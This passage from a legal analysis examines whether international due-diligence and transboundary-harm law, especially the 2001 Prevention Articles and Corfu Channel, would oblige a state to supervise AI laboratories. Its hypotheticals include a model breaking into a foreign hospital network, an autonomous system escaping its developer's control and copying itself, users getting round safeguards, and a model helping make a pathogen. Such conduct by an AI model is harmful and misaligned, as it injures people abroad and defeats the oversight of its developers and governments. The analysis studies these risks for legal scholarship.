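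In the debate on Ridings's report in July 2026, Oyarzábal proposed an order for the three main concepts. The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation. The duty of prevention would elaborate that rule in environmental law, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess environmental impact. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with that duty. He called this "one workable framing" and did not claim that the law was already structured this way.

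Under his proposal, B could rely on the no-harm rule for AI, because the rule would not be limited to the environment. But the detailed duties would remain in environmental law, and so would due diligence, if one takes his definition literally. A would have to avoid allowing serious harm from its laboratories, but nobody could say what precautions that required until states or courts worked them out.

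Oyarzábal was also wary of using environmental law as the template for other areas. Some of its elements may be too closely tied to the environment to apply elsewhere, though the Commission will be tempted to generalise from it because it has the most detailed practice. He wanted the Commission to compare different areas of law first and identify which elements they share. These might include an obligation to assess risks before a dangerous activity begins, but probably not a rule that depends on neighbouring states sharing a river.

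He also asked whether due diligence is essentially about territory, which matters for AI. The older cases concern a mine or a smelter in a known place. A laboratory in state A may run its model on computers in several countries, and state B would be better off under a duty based on A's power over the firm than under one based on where the machines are.

The International Law Commission has not yet adopted any rules on due diligence. Its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* page lists a chapter on the topic, chapter XI, in the draft annual report. The page also lists draft texts for several other topics, but none for due diligence.

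Governments comment on the Commission's work in the General Assembly's legal committee, known as the Sixth Committee, and their statements can be evidence of what they accept as law. The committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* page gives 26 October 2026 as the recommended start of the debate on the 2026 report. If the United States told the committee that due diligence exists only within particular rules, that would strengthen McDonald's case, and if many states endorsed a general duty, that would strengthen B's.

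### Claims that the duty covers AI

So far the claim that the duty covers AI has come from people outside government, who have made it cautiously. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. These agents are systems that can take actions, such as running code, with little human oversight.

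The post then says, without repeating "arguably", that states must try to prevent or mitigate harm to other states and to companies and individuals abroad, whether the agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. This duty is wider than the Corfu formula, which protects the rights of states, and the post does not name a government that has accepted such a duty for AI. The post is better evidence of how a lawyer might argue the point than of what the law is.

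The post's account of the cyber norms is easier to accept. It argues that an agent acting online is part of the environment those norms already cover, so states do not need to renegotiate them for AI. This seems right for an agent that breaks into a hospital's network. It works less well for a model that explains to its user how to make a pathogen, because that harm happens in a laboratory or a city, not on a network. Another argument, based on precaution and the right to life, might cover such a model, but it depends on what a government ought to foresee.

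The post acknowledges that foresight is a difficulty, because states usually answer for harms they could foresee and AI agents may behave unpredictably. It also says that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, but B's complaint does not depend on direct attribution.

### How strong state B's case is

If Corfu Channel states a general duty, B has a good case over an attack that A knew about and could have stopped. B would have to persuade a court that the attack violated one of its rights. An attack on a public hospital is a fairly favourable example, and the argument would be harder to make for a private one. B's case over the release is only arguable, because courts have developed the duty to look for danger in advance mainly in environmental cases.

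On McDonald's view, B would probably lose on the release and might also lose on the attack, depending on how narrowly the court read the Corfu rule. B would have a stronger case for some other AI harms. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliges its parties to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory. If someone in A used a model to develop one, B could invoke that treaty without having to prove a general duty, although the treaty does not address how a government should supervise an AI laboratory.

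The patchwork view gives B the widest choice of arguments, but B's chances of success would depend on the harm. They would be best if people died and the court accepted that A had human rights duties towards them, and worst if the damage was purely economic and occurred in peacetime, because B would again depend on the no-harm rule.

The case for a duty to stop a known attack seems fairly strong, since it needs only a modest extension of what the ICJ decided in 1949, though the United States would dispute it. The case for a duty to supervise AI development before anything has gone wrong is considerably weaker. It is a reasonable argument from environmental law, but no court has accepted it, and the cyber norms agreed by governments do not include such a duty.

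## Which AI risks count as transboundary harm

State B would like to use the 2001 Prevention Articles because they contain detailed duties, such as assessing risks and warning other states, that the general no-harm rule lacks. The Articles apply only if the laboratory's work falls within their scope, which articles 1 and 2 define. International law must not prohibit the activity, and the activity must take place in State A's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The activity must also carry a risk of causing significant harm in another state through its physical consequences. AI development usually meets the requirements about lawfulness and place, so the main difficulty is whether its consequences count as physical.

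The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities to its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, but decided against it. New technology would soon have made the list out of date, and outside a few fields such as nuclear power, the danger depends mainly on how and where people carry out the activity. A state therefore can't escape the articles just because their drafters didn't have AI models in mind. Nor can another state treat all AI development as hazardous, since a model that sorts photographs is unlikely to hurt anyone abroad.

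### Lawful activities

No general rule of international law prohibits building AI models, so the laboratory's work meets this requirement. The International Law Commission (2000) nearly dropped the requirement. Some members asked why it should matter whether an activity was prohibited, since the reasons for the prohibition might have nothing to do with the danger to the neighbouring state. Others wanted to keep the requirement, partly because it spared a victim from having to prove that the activity was unlawful. They also doubted that a state doing something illegal would notify its neighbours about it.

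Pemmaraju told the Commission in the same debate that the articles would cover lawful military activities, so A could not avoid the articles by moving the laboratory into its defence ministry. He also thought they would apply if one state considered the activity prohibited and the other did not. But if the laboratory was plainly building a biological weapon for A, the articles would not apply and B would rely on the ban on such weapons.

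### Territory, jurisdiction or control

If the laboratory trains its model in A, A is the state of origin, because the Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. The articles also apply to planned activities, so B could raise a training run with A before it begins.

Suppose the laboratory then runs the model on servers in state C. C has territorial jurisdiction over the servers, and the Commission gives territorial jurisdiction priority where jurisdictions compete. But A also has jurisdiction over the company's work in C, to the extent that international law allows A to regulate it, and the Commission's commentary requires states with concurrent jurisdiction to comply individually and, where appropriate, jointly. B therefore has an argument against both A and C, although how they would divide responsibility is a separate problem.

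The Commission meant "control" to cover states that govern a place without legal title, such as South Africa in Namibia, a case the ICJ considered in 1971. A's influence over a laboratory through contracts or export licences is not control in this sense, which limits how much the term helps B.

The harm must occur in another state's territory or in some other place under its jurisdiction or control, such as one of its ships on the high seas. The two states do not need to share a border, so a cyberattack from another continent meets this part of the definition, as does smoke from a neighbouring state.

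### How much harm is significant

Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. To be significant, the harm must have a real detrimental effect on matters such as human health, industry, property or agriculture, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards.

The Commission cited two arbitrations to support a threshold, although both used stricter words than "significant". The Trail Smelter tribunal required "serious consequence", and the tribunal in the Lake Lanoux case, between France and Spain, used "seriously". If a court decided that customary law still follows the older awards, B would have to prove more than the articles require. This would make no difference to a claim over a pandemic, but it could matter if the model shut down one hospital's booking system for an afternoon.

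The Commission also accepted that what counts as significant can change as people value something more. That probably helps B, since hospitals depend on their networks much more than they did in 2001.

### Probability and magnitude

Article 2 defines risk as "including" a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Read literally, the "and" might require B to prove both. Pemmaraju had redrafted the definition in 2000 to remove this confusion, but the "and" returned in the final text. The commentary establishes that either kind of risk is enough. Its June 2001 draft joined the two with "and", which the International Law Commission (2001) changed to "or" in the final version.

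Whether a risk counts depends on the combined effect of the probability and magnitude of harm, an idea the Commission took from a 1990 United Nations code on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes. The articles cover a range of risks between the two that article 2 names. They exclude a very low probability of merely significant harm, because the Commission did not want to impose duties on virtually every activity.

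The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real AI risk. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage.

| Chance in a year | Damage abroad if it happens | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $50 million | $15 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $50 million | $50,000 |

Suppose that $50 million of damage is significant but not disastrous. The articles would cover a 30% chance of that much damage in a given year. They would also cover a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, which has an expected loss nearly seven times as large. They would probably not cover a 0.1% chance of $50 million of damage.

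The Commission did not prescribe this calculation, and a court might give extra weight to a disaster from which a country could not recover. The articles also set no figure for "disastrous" and no period for measuring the probability. A 0.1% yearly chance becomes about 1% over ten years, so B would want to use a long period. B would also want to define the activity as the laboratory's whole programme rather than the release of one model.

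The harder problem for AI is estimating the probability of harm. An insurer can estimate the risk of a factory fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, relies here on the precautionary principle. It says the principle requires prudence and due diligence even where the science is uncertain, but it also cites the view that states have no uniform understanding of the principle. Precaution could reduce the evidence of danger that B needs, but it wouldn't make a financial loss count as physical harm.

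The International Law Commission judged risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer recognised or should have recognised. The laboratory's underestimating the danger is no defence, though what A's government had to know is a separate question. If no properly informed observer could have recognised the danger at the time, the activity did not involve a risk, however bad the eventual harm. In 1996 a working group of the Commission put forward, in square brackets, an option to cover activities that caused harm without any prior risk. Pemmaraju reports that the 1998 draft left such activities out.

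An activity can also become risky later. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. Similarly, a model might be safe enough at release but become dangerous six months later, when users discover how to get round its safeguards. The articles would apply to it from then on.

### The Institut's 2025 resolution

The Institut de Droit International's resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (August 2025) also uses the formula about low-probability disasters. Its definition of risk is almost the same as the Commission's but expressly includes long-term impacts. Under the resolution, due diligence includes appropriate precautionary measures if an activity may entail a risk of serious or irreversible harm.

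The resolution fills a gap in the 2001 articles, which do not protect the high seas as such. The interim report behind it, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023), explained that states already accepted a duty to prevent environmental harm in areas beyond national jurisdiction, but that the content of this duty remained unclear. The report found little concrete state practice on it.

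The resolution would give B little direct help. It does not require "physical consequences", but it protects only natural elements such as water, air, soil, plants and animals, and only on the high seas, in the deep seabed and in the atmosphere outside national airspace. It might cover a laboratory in A whose model designed a microbe that could damage ocean life, but it would not cover the hospital. Brunnée and Schrijver noted that some writers count the internet and software code as global commons, but the Institut chose a geographical definition.

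The resolution does show that some international lawyers still supported covering unlikely disasters 24 years later. That support is not entirely independent, because Pemmaraju also sat on the Institut's commission for the project. The Institut also described its purpose as clarifying and progressively developing the law, so not every article in the resolution necessarily reflects existing custom.

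### Why the harm must be physical

The Prevention Articles cover only harm caused through physical consequences. The International Law Commission thought this requirement was the most effective way to exclude harm from state policies "in monetary, socio-economic or similar fields", which it had agreed to do to keep the topic to a manageable size. For example, when a central bank raises interest rates, people in other countries may lose their jobs. If the Articles covered this, the bank's government might have to assess the risk of each decision and consult every affected state first.

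That requirement excludes some private activities as well as government policy. The articles do not cover a private trading system that crashes a foreign stock market, for example, because its consequences are financial.

The requirement applies to how the activity causes the harm. The Commission described an activity that has physical consequences across a border, which "in turn" result in significant harm. On this wording, B could probably claim for a factory's lost production after a power cut, because the loss follows from a physical event. It could not claim for the same loss if the factory had lost its customers to a better AI model in A.

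According to the commentary, the activity must also have a "physical quality" of its own, and the consequences must flow from that quality. This requirement is the hardest to apply to AI.

### Applying the elements to AI

A cyberattack that stops a power grid comes closest to qualifying as transboundary harm. Machines stop, hospitals lose electricity and people may die, and these are physical consequences in any ordinary sense, even if no equipment breaks. The harm would be significant unless the outage was very short. The remaining doubt is whether software has the physical quality that the articles require. The attack on B's hospital is similar if patients suffered, but it is harder to fit within the articles if the only result was the cost of repairing the network.

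Whether the articles cover an autonomous system beyond its developer's control depends on what the system might do. The consequences would be physical if it could shut down a water plant, but not if it could only copy itself to other computers and spend other people's money. B's argument is stronger here in one respect, because the danger comes from the system itself rather than from a criminal using it. A would again reply that software is not physical. B could answer that the model runs on machines that use electricity, but so does almost every business, so the requirement of physical consequences would then exclude hardly anything. The case for coverage is arguable, and fairly strong where physical damage abroad is a realistic possibility.

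A cyberattack that only copies data probably doesn't count as transboundary harm, because the owner still has the data and nothing physical has happened to persons, property or the environment. Many real attacks combine copying with physical damage. *Duties Owed*, Walton's 2017 article on state-sponsored attacks, describes the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which the attackers leaked thousands of confidential documents and destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers. If a similar attack came from a model in A, B could more easily argue that the articles cover the ruined machines than the leaked trade secrets. Copying could also count as part of a larger danger, for instance if the data were the passwords to a power station.

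Economic disruption most clearly falls outside the articles. B could not invoke them over unemployment, a market crash or the collapse of an industry that AI had made obsolete, however large the loss.

Smaller harms divide in much the same way. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, because its chatbot had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The articles would not cover this because reputational damage is not physical. Tran also imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model and gives people inaccurate health information. A patient who took the wrong medicine might suffer physical harm, so B could argue that the articles apply, but it would have to show that the danger was significant and that the patient's own decision did not break the causal link.

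### When a criminal uses the model

AI help with making a pathogen easily meets the requirements about harm, because an epidemic would kill people and cross borders on its own, and a low probability of disaster is enough. However, the model supplies only information, and a person must still make the pathogen and release it.

A would rely on the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile. Storing weapons does not itself cause anyone to use them in war. The stockpile may count as hazardous, but only because its contents might explode or catch fire by accident. Similarly, A would argue that a model is not hazardous merely because a terrorist might ask it for help.

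B has a partial answer in the drafting history. In the draft commentary of June 2001, the International Law Commission required the consequences to flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". It removed those words from the final commentary without explaining why. A can therefore no longer point to an express exclusion of intervening decisions, though the unexplained deletion doesn't show that the Commission decided to cover crimes by third parties. Even under the draft wording, a terrorist's choice was arguably not a "policy decision". The Commission also recognised elsewhere in the commentary that a chain of causation may have several intermediate links. But it kept the stockpile example, which counts against B because it closely resembles the pathogen case.

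The criminal's location could matter too. If he makes the pathogen in A and the disease spreads to B, something physical has crossed the border. If he is in B and consults the model over the internet, only information has crossed, so B has a weaker claim under the articles. The same problem arises if a criminal uses the model to attack the power grid, although his part should count less if the model carries out more of the attack by itself.

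The pathogen case is therefore arguable, despite being one of the gravest. B might do better to rely on Corfu Channel, where Albania had to pay although nobody had shown who laid the mines. B would then have to show that its claim falls within the Corfu rule, including that A knew of the danger.

### How broadly to read "physical"

The argument for a broad reading starts from the purpose of the limit, which was to keep monetary and social policy out of the articles. Covering an attack on a power grid would not bring them back in. The Commission also wrote that it "cannot forecast all the possible future forms of 'transboundary harm'", and it refused to list activities because technology changes. Its final commentary omits another phrase from the June draft, which required the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law". The omission makes it a little easier to argue that damage through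 software qualifies.

*Transboundary harm*, a page in a cyber law guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, notes that some scholars extend liability for transboundary harm to cyberspace. It also cites the Commission's requirement of physical consequences, which is an obstacle to that extension. Walton follows the legal scholar Xue Hanqin, for whom transboundary damage can include intangible economic loss and the causal link need not be physical. Under that test, copied trade secrets and some economic disruption might count. But Xue was describing transboundary damage in general, and her definition does not change the Commission's article 1, which requires physical consequences.

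The drafting history as a whole favours a narrower reading. According to Pemmaraju, the phrase "physical consequences" was already in a 1986 proposal. The 1996 working group kept it even in its option for activities that carried no prior risk. Pemmaraju also recalls that harm to the global commons did not readily fit the topic unless it had quantifiable physical effects on people, property or resources within some state's jurisdiction. The requirement survived 15 years of argument about nearly everything else, so it is unlikely to be a drafting accident. The unexplained deletions of 2001 may have been only editorial.

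A broad reading would also cause practical problems. The articles oblige the state of origin to require prior authorisation for risky activities and to notify and consult the states at risk. If intangible losses counted, these duties could apply to ordinary software whenever a fault might cost foreign companies money.

The most defensible reading is probably that the result must be physical but the tool need not be. This reading would cover the power grid and an escaped system that could shut down a water plant, but not copied data or market crashes. It would not by itself solve the problem of the criminal with the pathogen. It also fits poorly with the sentence requiring the activity itself to have a physical quality, which a court would have to treat as a loose description of factories and dams. A court might reasonably refuse, and B would then have to rely on the general no-harm rule.

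## What a government must know or foresee

Under the Corfu Channel rule, a state must not "knowingly" let others use its territory against the rights of other states. If state B relies on this rule in a claim about the hospital attack, it has to show what state A knew, and lawyers disagree about how much knowledge is enough. A may have known of the attack itself, or only that models like this one can break into hospital networks. Before the laboratory releases the model, a government can usually have only the more general knowledge.

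### From a known attack to a general risk

B's case is easiest if A actually knew of a specific act. ORF's *The responsibility to inspect*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, gives victims' reports and a state's own intelligence as examples of how a state might know. A knows about the intrusion if its cyber agency watches the model enter the hospital's network. It probably doesn't matter whether the agency told the regulator, because both are organs of A.

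B can also give A knowledge by notifying it. The group of governmental experts wrote in its 2021 report to the United Nations that an affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, and that acknowledging the notice does not mean agreeing with it. A notice fixes a date after which A cannot say that it was not told. It needs enough detail for A to investigate, such as a list of network addresses and times. A letter complaining that A's AI industry is reckless is too vague.

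A would probably have constructive knowledge if the laboratory had published test results in which the model broke into hospital systems, even if nobody at the regulator had read them. Costa Rica accepts this standard for cyberspace. In its view, a state may breach its duty if it knew or should have known of a harmful operation and failed to take reasonable action, and the harm followed.

Awareness of a general risk is a separate case, because State A may know that a type of model is dangerous without knowing that a particular attack is coming.

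Some situations fall between a specific act and a general risk. According to CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, criminals in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos run online fraud from large compounds at known locations, and have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The local authorities can foresee more fraud even though they cannot name the next victim. An AI service that A knew criminals were using every day would be a similar case. The commentary urges the UN's new cybersecurity body to define what level of knowledge triggers the duty, which governments have not yet done.

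### The UN experts and the Genocide judgment

The 2021 experts' formula, "aware or has been notified in good faith", leaves out constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known. But the experts also expected states to take reasonable steps to detect wrongful acts, which is odd if a state has no duty to act until it knows of one. UNIDIR lists the required level of knowledge among the questions that states have not settled. There is little material for settling it, since only 37 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). At least one of them accepts that a state must prevent harm when it knows of an identifiable risk that people under its jurisdiction intend a damaging operation.

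B would much prefer the test in the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the Bosnian Genocide judgment. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. The Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, though it did not find that Serbia had ordered or directed the killings, or that the authorities in Belgrade had been certain genocide was coming. The duty arose once Serbia learned, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk of genocide. Given what they knew of the situation around Srebrenica, the authorities could hardly have been unaware of that risk, and they did nothing to prevent the killings.

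This test differs from the experts' formula in two ways that would help B. A state can be at fault even if it did not know of the danger, provided it should have known, and that danger can be a serious risk rather than an act already under way. Under this test, A could owe a duty before the model attacked anyone, and B would not have to show that A could have predicted which hospital the model would attack.

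However, the judges said that they were interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting a rule for every duty to prevent. They also made the duty depend on a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serbs, and in 1993 the Court had ordered the government in Belgrade to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Few governments will ever have such a clear warning about an AI model. State A may have more power over a laboratory on its own territory than Serbia had over an army across the border, but State B would still have to prove that the risk was serious.

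### If ignorance were an excuse

As Albania's experience suggests, a rule that required actual knowledge would reward governments for not looking for risks. If state A tests AI models and state C does not, C would be legally safer under such a rule because it had been careless.

Constructive knowledge reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because what C ought to have known depends on what it ought to have done to find out. If C had no duty to test models, it can reply that a reasonable government would not have known either. The Corfu judgment does not settle this, because the Court did not say that Albania had to watch the channel.

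Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, would close this gap with a duty to monitor cyber networks and infrastructure, arguing that monitoring is the most important step in fulfilling the obligation to prevent cyber harm. This goes well beyond the position of the 2021 experts, who did not expect states to monitor everything. Okwori mentions state capacity and privacy as concerns but defers discussing them, although they are the main reasons to doubt that the duty exists.

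Network monitoring can mean intercepting the communications of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but found that the British system lacked adequate safeguards, including independent authorisation at the outset. A duty to monitor would therefore need limits that protect privacy, so that states could comply with it without breaching human rights law.

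Many governments lack the staff and equipment to watch their networks. Oyarzábal wants the International Law Commission to take each state's abilities into account without making the standard completely relative, and to consider how other states could help those that cannot manage alone. *Revisiting due diligence in cyberspace*, an article on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), also argues that a state's duty to detect botnets varies with its capacity, and adds a duty to build more capacity.

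Oyarzábal also argues that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know, and he has asked the Commission for a fuller analysis of "ought to have known". If software can now spot an attack that no analyst would have noticed ten years ago, a government that could easily have run the software has a weaker excuse for missing the attack. But network monitoring would reveal the attack on the hospital only once it had started, and it would not help A detect a dangerous model still in training.

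A would have to monitor laboratories to do that, and a duty to monitor them is easier to defend than Okwori's. Only a few firms build the most capable models, and the states that host them are mostly rich. The privacy objection is much weaker here because the regulator would read test results rather than private messages, though it would be stronger if the regulator wanted to see what users type. Firms would object that inspectors might leak trade secrets. Officials also might not understand what they were shown. Neither problem seems serious enough to justify the government knowing nothing. This is an argument about what the law should require, and no court has held that the law already imposes this duty.

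### Precaution and its disputed status

So far the question has been what A knew about facts that someone could have checked. With advanced AI, even scientists may not know the relevant facts. The main legal response to this problem is the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration on environment and development, which governments adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

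Lawyers use the precautionary principle to support claims of different strength. The most modest is that a state may act before the science is certain. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that a government making health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state could use the same reasoning to defend restrictions on AI models against a trade complaint.

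International law can require a state to act before harm is certain. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence, and said that a state sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The tribunal's 2024 climate opinion also requires states to apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

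Some lawyers go further and would make the developer prove that its activity is safe. There is a treaty precedent for this. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste in the north-east Atlantic had to report studies showing that the dumping would do no harm. But in the 2010 Pulp Mills case, between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ declined to find that precaution alone reverses the burden of proof.

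It is also unclear whether precaution binds states outside the treaties that mention it. The seabed chamber saw only a "trend" towards making it customary law, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. Some writers say it now has a role outside environmental law, while Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it was restricted to the environment. The later decisions have strengthened precaution considerably, but both concern the sea and give courts no guidance on software.

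### Druzin, Boute and Ramsden on extinction

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, have made the most ambitious use of precaution for AI. Their argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* runs roughly as follows:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Scientists do not agree on how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. International law requires states to take precautions against serious or irreversible threats even where the science is uncertain, and this is no longer limited to the environment.
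3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including those that private companies create, and this obligation includes precaution.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction.

A non-zero probability of extinction is not enough to create a duty to regulate. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists reviewed and rejected the idea, but they could not have proved that the probability was exactly zero. If any non-zero risk of extinction triggered a duty to regulate, the duty would have applied regardless of their review. Regulation also carries risks, such as delaying a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of precaution for this reason, since they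 can forbid both acting and not acting.

The legal tests require more than a theoretical possibility of harm. The Seabed Disputes Chamber required plausible indications of risk, and the UN Human Rights Committee requires a threat to be reasonably foreseeable. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that theoretical uncertainty, which always remains because science can never prove anything completely safe, is not enough. The 2001 Prevention Articles cover a low probability of disaster, but only if a properly informed observer could recognise the risk.

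Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also argue that many AI experts are alarmed. This is a better argument than the one about zero, but their survey evidence for it is weaker than it looks. They report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher. The respondents, who were researchers working on language, judged whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was. The 10% figure appears to come from a different survey that year, in which the median answer was 5%. Even a 5% risk would be alarming in a power station. But the figure summarises opinions, and a court would want to know what evidence the experts had for them.

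Such evidence is harder to find for extinction than for most of the risks that courts have considered. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden themselves class extinction from AI as a threat whose very existence scientists dispute, rather than a known hazard of unknown probability. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis conclude that regulation should wait until regulators know more, but extinction may happen before they do. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, made this point about conclusive proof in the 1991 climate negotiations when he said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

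Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, so he is less of an opponent here than people who cite him against AI regulation suggest. The two sides mainly disagree about whether extinction from AI has become plausible enough to count as such a catastrophe, which depends more on evidence about AI than on any legal principle.

Legal authorities give mixed support for applying precaution to the right to life. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), about a teacher who attacked a pupil's family, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden prefer the UN Human Rights Committee's broader wording of 2019, which includes threats that are not imminent and may never cause a death. But the Committee's comments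 do not bind states, and it endorsed precaution only for environmental dangers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also cite Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), in which the Committee considered the danger to Torres Strait Islanders from sea level rise over the next 10 to 15 years. The Islanders lost their right-to-life claim, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

Their European cases on dangerous activities are more useful, though not quite in the way they use them. They cite Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) for a duty to deal with threats that have not yet materialised. In that case, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip outside Istanbul killed 39 people two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger. The court held Turkey responsible for failing to act on a specific warning, which is quite different from failing to act on an uncertain risk of extinction.

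Extinction would kill everyone in A as well as in B, so if A must regulate its laboratories to protect its own population, people in B benefit whether or not A owes them anything. The common objection that states owe no human rights duties to people abroad therefore matters less than usual. A may indeed owe no such duty to patients in B, since the European Court of Human Rights refused in 2024 to accept that states owe these duties to people abroad just because the states' emissions affect them.

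The argument therefore supports a duty for A to investigate and take proportionate precautions when there are credible signs that a model could cause mass deaths, even if respected scientists disagree. It does not support the paper's stronger suggestion that A should keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are fully understood, a standard that few medicines would meet.

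### How science made climate harm foreseeable

Foreseeability was easy to establish in the climate advisory opinions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988, assesses the published research every few years. Scientists draft its reports, and governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, so a government that had approved them could hardly claim not to know that emissions cause harm. The law of the sea tribunal relied heavily on these reports in 2024, and in 2025 the ICJ treated them as the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change.

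The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel, so those governments would have trouble claiming that they had never heard of the risks it describes. But governments do not approve its text line by line, so a state can say that it never accepted the findings. The 2025 edition says that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control over AI range from implausible to likely. A court could infer from this that A knew of a serious debate, though not that A knew the danger was real.

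The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of its own in August 2025. Its 40 members must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. These reports may come to carry more legal weight because the Assembly represents nearly every state. But they would still mostly describe AI in general, and B needs evidence about the model that attacked the hospital.

Developers' system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, are better evidence for that purpose. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to anyone trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. After a public statement like that, the government of the developer's home state ought at least to ask questions. But Anthropic had not found that the model could give such help.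 Firms also choose which tests to run and what to publish, so a system card that reports no serious risk is weak evidence that A had nothing to worry about.

Government testing institutes are the most direct route to actual knowledge. The British and American governments both have bodies that test advanced models, often before release and by agreement with the developer. If A's institute finds that a model can break into hospital networks, B need not argue about what A should have known, because A's officials have the result. But B may never see the result, and a government that fears liability could close its institute. These problems are another reason to judge governments by what they ought to have known. Incidents such as the AI intrusions of 2026 can also put governments on notice.

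Disagreement among experts would probably weaken B's case most if B based it on the risk of extinction. A court would look at each danger separately, and scientists who disagree about whether AI will escape human control can still agree that a particular model can break into a network. In Öneryıldız, the European Court of Human Rights held that the Turkish authorities should have acted on a report about a single rubbish tip, although they had no body like the IPCC to warn them.

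## How closely a state must supervise AI developers

Suppose state B proves that state A should have known the laboratory's model could break into hospital networks. A may answer that it took reasonable care, since it had a cybersecurity law and an official met the laboratory every few months. A court would then have to decide what a careful government would do about a dangerous private business.

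The 2001 Prevention Articles contain the fullest general account of the standard of care. They may not cover the hospital attack, because they require physical consequences, but a court applying a wider no-harm rule to AI would probably still consult them on that standard. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea similarly used the commentary to the Articles to explain what a mining treaty required.

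### Laws, inspectors and permits

Article 3 requires "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm. In its commentary, the International Law Commission expects a government to form a policy on the hazard and carry it out through legislation, regulations and enforcement. It describes the necessary care as that of a "good Government", which has a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. A state would therefore have to pay for officials who understand AI, while developers would bear the cost of their own precautions.

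The commentary also addresses whether a state must look for dangers, a question Corfu Channel left open. The Commission wrote that a state must take appropriate measures to identify which activities carry a risk of significant harm, and must keep doing so. A government that never asked what its laboratories were building would struggle to meet this standard.

Under article 5, states must take the necessary legislative, administrative or other action, including "suitable monitoring mechanisms". The Commission had in mind the inspections that governments usually carry out at hazardous sites, and did not expect officials to run the business. If a private firm carries out the activity, the state only has to set up an appropriate regulatory framework and apply it. B could complain if nobody in A's government had the job of checking whether the laboratory had looked for flaws in the model, but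 not just because A's officials had missed one.

Article 6 is the most demanding of the three. A state must require its prior authorisation for any activity within the scope of the articles, any major change to such an activity, and any change that would make a harmless activity dangerous. The rule also applies to existing businesses, although the Commission accepted that they might need time to comply. If a firm breaks the terms of its permit, the state must take appropriate action and, where necessary, withdraw the permit.

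The Commission's examples of a major change include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. For an AI laboratory, the equivalents might be training a much larger model or letting a model run code on the open internet. The case for prior authorisation is even stronger for publishing a model's weights, because withdrawing the permit afterwards would not undo the release.

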